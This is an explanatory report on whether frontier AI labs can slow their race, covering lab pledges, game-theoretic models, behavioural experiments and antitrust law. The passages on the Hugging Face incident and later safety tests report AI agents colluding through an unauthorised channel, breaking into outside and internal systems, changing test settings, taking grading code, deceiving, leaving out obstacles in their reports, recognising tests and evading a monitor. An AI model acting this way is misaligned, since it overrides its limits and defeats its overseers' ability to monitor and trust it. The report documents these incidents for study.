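Two of these limits fall within the range of serious forecasts. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%, though he argues that a model that assumes a full-speed takeoff should use a higher figure. The median forecasts he cites of the takeoff period's length range from 9 to 18 months, so the main case is at the slow end of that range.

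The race doesn't necessarily stop when the calibration fails. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075, the labs put 95% of their compute into research when he shortens the takeoff to 9 or 12 months, and 33% when he lengthens it to 36 months. The crowding claim doesn't require the labs to put in exactly 50%, so these failures weaken the specific percentages more than the argument.

A more basic assumption is that waiting makes AI safer. If safety research made no progress over time, a slower race would only add months of exposure, so racing labs would not choose to slow down and a common rule would not require it. At three quarters of the learning rate Gan assumes, three labs already race at the maximum and the risk reaches 89%. How much an extra lab matters therefore depends partly on how much safer a year of research would make the next model, which the labs' economics cannot settle.

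## The labs call for a slower pace, July to December 2026

In January 2026 Amodei thought slowing AI down was basically impossible, because authoritarian states would carry on if democracies held back. By September he was asking every frontier lab to slow down. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that he gave two reasons: AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

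### What changed over the summer

Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But by late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building new models a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

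In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had been using an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack, which lasted several days. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. According to OpenAI, five agents also got into its own research computers on 19 July, changed the test's settings and took private grading code.

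The investigators were two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), which reports that the agents worked together toward goals none could have achieved alone. A lab that tests its agents one at a time could therefore miss the danger. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz found METR's account far more alarming than OpenAI's own report, which he thought included little about the company's decisions or safety culture.

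The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei argued that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his judgement about where a trend is heading, which the July attack can't confirm. The problem was wider than one company. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission, and Meta has also disclosed an incident.

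The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the attack. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. This fits the crowding claim, although Duball doesn't say whether the executives were hurrying because of a rival's progress.

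OpenAI had another security incident in September, when an internal model got around safeguards and gained access to the internet. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI responded by delaying the training of its most powerful models, but didn't say for how long.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, at the end of a week in which Anthropic employees had warned publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. He argued that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His plan has three steps, each of which needs more people to agree than the one before:

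1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives a team of outside assessors continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the lab is keeping its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
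3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, embedded evaluators. These evaluators don't slow anything down, but the other steps would be hard to enforce without them. If a lab let its evaluators publish what they found, its rivals could have better evidence than its word that it was keeping to a slower pace.

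Amodei also explained why he wanted extra time now when he hadn't supported the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He wrote that the models of 2023 could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any great extent, so researchers had little to learn from studying them. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thinks another year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk.

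Altman and Musk backed the essay within minutes of its publication, and Google supported a slower pace within a day. The quick replies show that the idea already had support at the top of the labs, but endorsing it doesn't commit anyone to a particular delay.

Puel describes Amodei's commitment as modest but the first that any lab has made unilaterally. He overlooks Anthropic's earlier promise to pause, which the company dropped in February. The new commitment is narrower because it lets outsiders watch the company but doesn't require it to stop under any conditions.

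### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and that day he ordered federal agencies to use the term. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

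The accord is a page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls that it says companies should have:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use, and that prevent it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
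- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord acknowledges that governments might eventually turn its measures into law, but it creates no legal duties and sets no limit on speed. Duball found no enforcement mechanism in it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

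In Mascellino's account, the outside auditor reports to the company's board and doesn't have to share its findings with the public or the other five signatories. The accord could therefore make each company safer without making it more confident about its rivals. The regular meetings might do more to build trust, depending on what the companies are willing to tell one another. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, but an annual audit could satisfy the third item on the list without giving any outsider the access an employee has.

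Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks thought the job was done. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only liability, regulation and a change in the race dynamics would reduce the harm. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, covered both the accord and the launch of Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

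### A shelved model and outsiders in the labs

The day before the signing, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

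This is the clearest case of the autumn in which a lab tested a model, disliked the result and gave up a planned product. It also shows how brief the effect of such a decision can be, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November and customers got a better model only a few weeks later than planned. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 in simulated workplace tasks and did about as well on most of the company's alignment tests. In two tests, though, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. The model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, so good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

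Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees the access that Amodei had promised. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

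Karpf's objection still applies, since the evaluators can stay only as long as the labs want them. But outside testers had already found problems that OpenAI needed to fix. In October, METR described several ways for an agent to avoid the system that OpenAI had been using in July to monitor its internal agents. Two researchers had tested the system for three weeks with deep access. When they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from trial and error. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Voluntary access helped here, since OpenAI had no legal duty to let the researchers in, but a lab with more to hide might not have invited them.

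### The announcements of 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It was the company's first delay of this kind since he called for a slower pace. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

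He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is half of a three-month lead. The effect is smaller in Gan's model. If three labs are level and one falls six weeks behind, its chance of winning drops, very roughly, from 33% to 31%. Anthropic may also lose less than six weeks of progress, because it can keep improving its existing models and use the freed chips for other work.

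Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that the essay contained other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If that move lasts, it could matter more than the delay, since it would also reduce work on capabilities after January.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement.

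At today's pace, the 14-day wait would slow research very little. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research and its successor arrives 90 days later. Without the wait, Anthropic gets the equivalent of 180 days of research at the old speed. With it, the company gets 14 days at the old speed and 76 at double speed, equivalent to 166 days, a loss of about 8%. But if AI shortened the gap between models to 28 days, the wait would take up half of it. And however fast research became, no more than 26 models a year could each help build the next. The rule would therefore slow Anthropic more in the situation Amodei worries about, provided that the company, which has called the rule experimental, still kept it then.

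On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits, which would change over time, on how much smarter than people AI may become. They also wanted labs to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new level of capability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they want the labs to agree on these limits. The proposal doesn't hold OpenAI back until the labs agree.

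Altman and Brockman also defend competition in the essay, writing that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, much as Brockman argued in 2016. They think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concluded that the proposal was "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because a rule requiring safeguards before each step could stop a lab that didn't have them. Whether it did would depend on who set the levels and who judged the safeguards.

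Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. If that failed, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

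### What the labs did not slow down

The labs were still releasing new models two months after endorsing a slower pace. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in October. By 17 November, it ranked Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

Nothing in the autumn's releases suggests that the labs had started to slow down. But the releases don't prove that the endorsements were empty. The labs had probably begun work on these models before September, and a delay to pre-training in November would affect releases only in 2027.

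OpenAI also kept releasing products. On the day Brockman signed the accord, the company held its annual developer event and introduced more independent AI products, including a personal assistant. Basu reported that it was also seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In early December, two days after Altman and Brockman's essay, OpenAI opened its personal agents to subscribers paying $20 a month.

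The table compares what the labs did or proposed. Only some of the entries slow anything down, and the table includes evaluators because they could verify the rest.

| Who and what | How long | What it held back | Can outsiders verify it? | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays training, September | Lotz gives no length | Training of its most powerful models | Not from public evidence | No |
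| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A successor came out in mid-November | A public release planned for October | The missing release, yes; use inside OpenAI, no | No |
| Six companies sign the White House Accord, September | No end date reported | Nothing | Auditors can check the controls but report to the board | No stated condition |
| Anthropic admits METR, October | Ongoing | Nothing | Yes, through METR's reports, with narrow redactions | No |
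| OpenAI admits four assessors, November | Ongoing | Nothing | Partly, within agreed scopes and with possible delays | No |
| Anthropic delays pre-training, November | At least six weeks, to January | Its next model | METR could, if its access covers the training schedule | No |
| Anthropic's waiting period, announced in November | 14 days for each frontier model | Use of the model in capability research | METR could, with access to records of internal use | No |
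| OpenAI proposes limits on capability, November | Not yet set | Nothing yet | Not yet | Yes, labs would have to agree |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI held anything back, and neither made its measures conditional on what rivals did. Their safety frameworks, by contrast, contain clauses that could let them do less if a rival is careless. But the delays of known length last only weeks. Limits that might last longer, such as those in Amodei's second step or OpenAI's essay, still need an agreement or a law.

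### Caution, salesmanship or both

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, ten weeks after Amodei's first essay. The company's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". One could reasonably suspect that talk of danger was partly a way to sell shares. Saying that its product is almost too dangerous to build can make a company look both powerful and responsible, and a rule that slows every lab helps whichever one is ahead.

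The timing only partly fits that suspicion. Anthropic announced its pre-training delay 11 days after the shares began trading, too late to help the sale. But investors might have paid less if they had known about the delay earlier. The warning in the prospectus is poor evidence for either side, because companies selling shares have a legal reason to list everything that could go wrong.

OpenAI's motives are just as hard to judge. Altman postponed the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but this was less of a sacrifice than it looks, because a company that can raise $30 billion privately doesn't need a listing so urgently. OpenAI had also been through the Hugging Face attack. A class action over the break-in was under way by the end of September, and California sued in November. OpenAI's caution after that could come from fear of the courts, though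 it would still make the models safer.

The case for sincerity is stronger where a lab gave something up. OpenAI gave up a model it had planned to sell. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks in a race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks is measured in months, and it let METR publish reports that Anthropic cannot veto. Amodei had also been writing about AI's dangers since 2016, long before he owned shares in Anthropic.

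Still, most of these decisions also made business sense. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and better security protects valuable weights from theft. The 14-day wait brings Anthropic no such benefit, so it is better evidence of concern about the wider risk, but it is also one of the least burdensome measures on the list. Both motives were probably at work. The autumn's decisions rarely forced either company to choose between them, whereas a delay long enough for a lab to lose its place at the front would.

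## Whether rivals slow down when one of them does

When Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, no rival had promised to do the same. How much the delay slows the race depends on how the other labs respond. They could slow down too, carry on as before, or speed up because a strong competitor's delay gives them a chance to gain ground. Economic models can predict any of these responses, depending on what they assume about the labs.

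### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, and can see how capable the other is. A safety threshold rises at a fixed fraction of full speed as researchers learn to control more capable AI. No disaster can happen while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If the more capable firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

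A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. In a hypothetical example, a month of full-speed progress raises a firm's profits by 3% and reduces its rival's by 2%, while the threshold rises half as fast as capability does at full speed. The hazard stays the same no matter how far the leader is above the threshold.

Each firm's profits grow by 1% a month if both race, and by 0.5% if both pace along the threshold at half speed. Racing exposes both firms to the hazard, but if the hazard is below 0.5% a month, the extra growth leaves both better off. An agreement to pace can't last, because either firm can get at least the racing payoff by going at full speed, whatever the other does.

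Now suppose that one firm is slightly ahead, right on the threshold, and is sure its rival will always race. If the leader stays there for a month, it ends the month half a month less capable than it could have been, which costs it 1.5% of its profits from then on. In return, neither firm faces the hazard that month, because the rival is still behind. If the hazard is above 1.5% a month, the leader does better by waiting, even if it doesn't trust its rival. Above that level, two firms racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

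In general, if the threshold rises at a fraction *g* of full speed, and a month of progress adds *α* to a firm's profits and takes *β* from its rival's, the lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and the upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)*α*. More profitable progress raises both, so it takes a greater danger to hold the firms back. If a month of progress added 20% to profits instead of 3%, the upper cutoff would be 10% a month. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less speed.

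### When expectations decide

Between the cutoffs, at a hazard of 1% a month for example, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The leader's best choice depends on what it expects the firms to do after its rival catches up. If both will then pace, slowing down now leads to lasting safety, but if the rival will keep racing, the leader gives up its advantage for a short period of safety. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case of this kind, in which a leader that waits and then has to race anyway earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Waiting is therefore a mistake, although it reduces the leader's earnings by only about 1.5%.

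This is the assurance game again, except that in both equilibria the follower races until it catches up. So if OpenAI and Google work at full speed while Anthropic waits, that doesn't show they would refuse to slow down once they caught up.

Firms can also leave it too late to pause. A model that is already above the threshold stays dangerous while its developer waits for safety research to catch up. In the example, suppose the hazard is 1% a month and firms discount future profits by 2% a month. Two evenly matched firms will pause if they are no more than about 11.6 months of full-speed work above the threshold, which means waiting up to 23 months. If they are further above it, waiting is not worth it to them, and they race forever. A greater hazard makes firms willing to wait longer, but there is still a limit, which is about 20 months of work at a hazard of 2% a month.

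In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe never deters anyone from racing, because it harms players equally whether they go first or second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader's capability creates danger, so a leader that stops at the threshold removes the danger until its rival overtakes it. Stopping would protect the leader less if a lab six months behind could also lose control of its AI.

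Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know where the threshold is. Real labs have no agreed way to measure how much capability researchers can safely control, so two labs that wanted to stay below the threshold could disagree about whether they had passed it.

### What a rival can hide

Labs use new models internally before they release them, so a lab could appear to be pacing while it races in private. Fudenberg and Koh add this possibility to their model by letting each firm see its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. Each firm paces until it sees that its rival has raced, and from then on it races too.

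This threat works less well when discovery takes longer. If the threshold rises at half speed, a firm that races unseen for six months gains a lead of three months, and it keeps that lead even after its rival starts to race. With the numbers from the example, mutual restraint survives if the lag is no longer than this:

| Hazard above the threshold, % a month | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
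|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | No lag is short enough |
| 0.55 | About 3 months |
| 0.6 | About 7 months |
| 1 | About 40 months |
| 1.5 or more | Any lag |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. If the danger is much larger, firms have good reason to hold back even if they can't check on each other for years. But each lab acts on its own estimate of the danger, and a lab whose estimate is near the lower cutoff would need to see its rivals' progress quickly in order to hold back.

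The model's reward for cheating is probably too large, because real labs often catch up with a leader. In the model, only deployed AI systems create risk, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still being tested. A secret race could cause a disaster before anyone discovered the race.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay before that progress is revealed.

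### When one lab of three holds back

Labs in Gan's model can't respond to each other month by month, so he asks what research share two labs would choose if they knew the third had committed to a lower share. Without restraint, all three choose 50%, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three adopted the restrained share | Restrained lab's chance of the prize |
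|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

The last column follows from Gan's formula for the contest. If one lab alone keeps to 0.06%, the share a common rule would set, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. The risk falls only 27% as much as it would if all three labs did the same.

Most of that reduction comes from the restrained lab's own work becoming less dangerous. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would have been about 61%, so their slowing down lowers it by only four more percentage points.

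The rivals respond so little because one lab's restraint has two opposing effects on them. When one competitor is almost out of the race, each of the other two has nearly a 50% chance of winning instead of 33%. Each then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But a month's head start also changes a lab's chances most when they are close to 50%, which is a reason to speed up. The first effect is slightly larger, so the competitive gain from arriving a month earlier falls only from 2.5% of a lab's expected stake to about 2.25%.

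The balance also depends on the number of labs. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*, and by speeding up if it is less, where *N* is the number of labs and *B* is what every lab keeps if there is no catastrophe. The threshold is 0 for two labs, 3*B* for three, 8*B* for four and 15*B* for five.

With Gan's prize of 3*B*, if one lab slowed down a little, a lone rival would therefore slow down too, two rivals would hardly react, and three or four would have a reason to speed up. This adds to the crowding claim, because extra labs can make rivals less likely to follow a lab that slows down. In Gan's main case, though, four labs are already going as fast as they can, so they couldn't speed up.

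On this account, Anthropic's six-week delay would probably change its rivals' speed very little, because it has more than one close rival. A voluntary pledge by every lab to slow down wouldn't hold either, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. At such a low research share, another month of waiting avoids far less danger than a racing lab would need to justify the delay.

### Why a commitment might achieve more

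Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitment than Gan is. They list devices that bind a firm to its promises among the policies that can improve welfare "in some environments". They don't claim that one firm's commitment always slows the others, but commitment can work in more ways under their assumptions than under Gan's.

The two models differ mainly in what a less hurried lab can do with its resources. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm can move staff and chips into safety if a rival's commitment makes speed less urgent. Gan's model fixes each lab's safety share at 5%, so compute moved out of capability research goes to serving customers and improves safety only by delaying AGI.

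A commitment to slow down may also help when there are so many firms that each expects to lose by reaching AGI and races only because a rival might build it first. If one firm credibly slows down, the others should have less reason to race. This doesn't apply to the labs in Gan's model, because each gains by reaching the end of the takeoff period safely.

Committing to slow down could also backfire when chips are scarce, because if the lab stops buying them, its rivals may buy them instead and go faster. Gan's model leaves this out because each lab in it has its own supply of compute. A lab that wants to slow the whole industry might therefore do better to keep its chips and use them for safety research or to serve customers.

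### Audits that leave speed free

The White House Accord commits companies to safety controls and audits, but not to a particular pace of development. Gan estimates what such an agreement could achieve if the audits led every lab to do more safety research.

| Share of compute for safety | Research share when labs race | Chance of catastrophe when labs race | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
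| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In Gan's model, the labs race faster as they become safer, because each month they save adds less danger. At a 25% safety share, they put all their remaining compute into capability research and leave none for customers. This unrealistic result occurs because Gan leaves income from customers out of the labs' payoffs.

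The same thing happens if audits make safety research more productive instead of increasing its share. Suppose each month of safety research produces 25% more knowledge. If labs kept their research share at 50%, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But they raise their share to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. In the cases Gan calculated, racing cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit.

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes restraint easier, which seems to contradict Gan's result. In their model, there is a safe speed, and better safety research raises it, so a firm that stays safe gives up less. In Gan's model, every speed carries some danger, so better research makes going faster less risky. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether safety researchers can ever show that a given level of capability is safe.

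Audits can be valuable even if they don't slow the race. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share to 25% cuts the risk by 21 percentage points, compared with 18 points when one of the three labs almost drops out. Raising the safety share would also be easier to ask of a company than almost dropping out. But the accord doesn't require any particular safety share, and Gan's model doesn't measure how well auditors do their work. Turning the accord's controls into law would make them binding but would still leave each lab free to choose its speed.

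### People in a race game

The economic models assume that labs calculate what is best for them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests what people actually do. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others had run out of time or failed a test of the rules.

Each person played a company in a race against one other. A Safe choice moved it one step, while an Unsafe one moved it a step and a half and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could lose all their earnings from the game. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who always chose Unsafe, and proportionally lower for those who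 chose it less often.

| Maximum risk | People analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

People facing the 90% risk were no more careful than those facing 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting any data that they would be. At 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect only about 7 points each, compared with 59 for two who always chose Safe. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices either. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe more often.

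This is some evidence against the idea that enough danger will stop a race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that a theoretical model of the same game predicts 98% unsafe choices at the 60% risk and only 2% at 90%. The model assumes that strategies spread when they earn more. People playing one short game had little time to learn which strategies earn more, so experienced players might respond more strongly to danger.

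The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. A player who had last chosen Safe and was otherwise 50% likely to choose Unsafe was about 65% likely to do so if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players were also more likely to choose Safe after their opponent did. If lab executives behave similarly, rivals could follow a lab that slows down as well as one that speeds up.

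The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step behind was associated with an increase in the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 57%. This result is barely statistically significant when the analysis includes each player's first choice (*p* = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (*p* = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with players who were ahead more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions failed, and they caution that the patterns don't establish cause and effect.

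### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same two-player game, and compared 60 players from each model with 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time.

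People also varied more among themselves. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play and found people in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three. A model could therefore match people's average and still be a poor substitute for them.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 games with three to five players, using two small OpenAI models. These were the rates of unsafe choices:

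| Players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less careful as rivals joined. But this is not good evidence against the claim that crowding reduces care, since adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. The choice of model mattered far more than the number of players.

Falling behind had no consistent effect either. In these larger games, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. But when the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. This may be because unsafe choices put players in the lead, so the leaders were often the ones already inclined to make them.

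It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the game correctly only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The other models may have done better, but a plausible series of moves doesn't show that a model understood what it was doing.

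### From games to companies

Games like these can show whether a pressure affects behaviour when the researcher controls the rules, but not how strongly it affects a company. Executives, boards and investors shape a lab's decisions over months, with billions of dollars at stake instead of a £2 prize. The players also couldn't negotiate, sign an agreement or send an inspector, so the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when labs can do these things.

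A disaster hurt only the player who took the risk, so a player who fell behind had no reason to want the leader to be careful. The experiment with people also didn't vary the number of rivals, so it can't show whether five labs race harder than two. A better test would add players while keeping the payoffs comparable, make a disaster hurt everyone, and let players in some groups inspect each other's choices.

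### What labs would need to see

A lab whose restraint depends on what its rivals do needs a way to check on them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists what somebody would have to observe to enforce different rules for slowing down. The table combines two rules that need the same check.

| Rule | What somebody must check |
|---|---|
| A minimum share of compute for safety research, with or without one for customers | How the lab classifies its compute, and what safety research it publishes |
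| A pause, with all compute serving customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| A pause, with the freed compute going to safety research | That dedicated capability research has stopped, and that the safety compute really does safety research |
| A delay before new models help with research | Which model the capability researchers use |
| A ceiling on monthly risk | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

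Some of these checks are much harder than others. An industry-wide version of Anthropic's 14-day wait might be fairly easy to monitor, because records of internal use could show which model researchers were using. Classifying research is harder, because work that makes a model follow instructions better can also make it a better product. A ceiling on risk would target the danger most directly, but Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk. Two honest assessors could therefore disagree about whether a lab was over the limit.

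The checks would also have to be quick. In Gan's main model, if three evenly matched labs agreed to a common pace and one secretly gained three months, its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33% to about 39%. An annual audit could miss the violation until that lab was already ahead. The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI could notice much sooner, but OpenAI can ask them to delay publication, which restores some of the lag that Fudenberg and Koh warn about.

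An evaluator could confirm to rivals that a lab was within an agreed limit without revealing how capable its best model was. This would avoid some of the danger in Tan's model, where verification slows the race during development but can set off a rush at the end. But if the lab broke the limit, the evaluator would have to say so, and the warning could restart the race.

Even perfect inspection would reveal only what a rival is doing now. When the danger is moderate, a leader also needs to know whether its rival will slow down after catching up, which no evaluator can observe. The rival could make a promise to slow down more believable by accepting a penalty for breaking it, or by agreeing to a rule it couldn't withdraw from on its own.

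## Antitrust law and proposals for a binding limit

A rule that no lab could opt out of on its own would have to be a contract between the labs or a law, and the contract might be illegal. American antitrust law protects competition because it usually gives customers better and cheaper products. An agreement to improve products more slowly takes away some of that benefit, and courts have little room to consider that the competition might also be dangerous.

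### What rivals may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it in two ways, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. They usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, without requiring proof that the particular agreement did harm. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which compares the harm to competition with the benefit.

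Under the rule of reason, the plaintiffs must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for example by raising prices or making products worse. The companies must then show that it helped competition. If they do, the plaintiffs may still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit, or that the harm outweighs the benefit.

Under antitrust law, it is hard to count safety as a benefit of an agreement among competitors. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public, an argument similar to the crowding claim about AI labs. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption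 that competition is good and only Congress can make an exception.

Joint safety standards are easier to defend because labs can agree on how to test for a dangerous ability, or tell each other about accidents, while each still decides what to build and when to sell it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. The labs could argue that such work helps competition, because customers can compare models' safety only if labs test them in similar ways.

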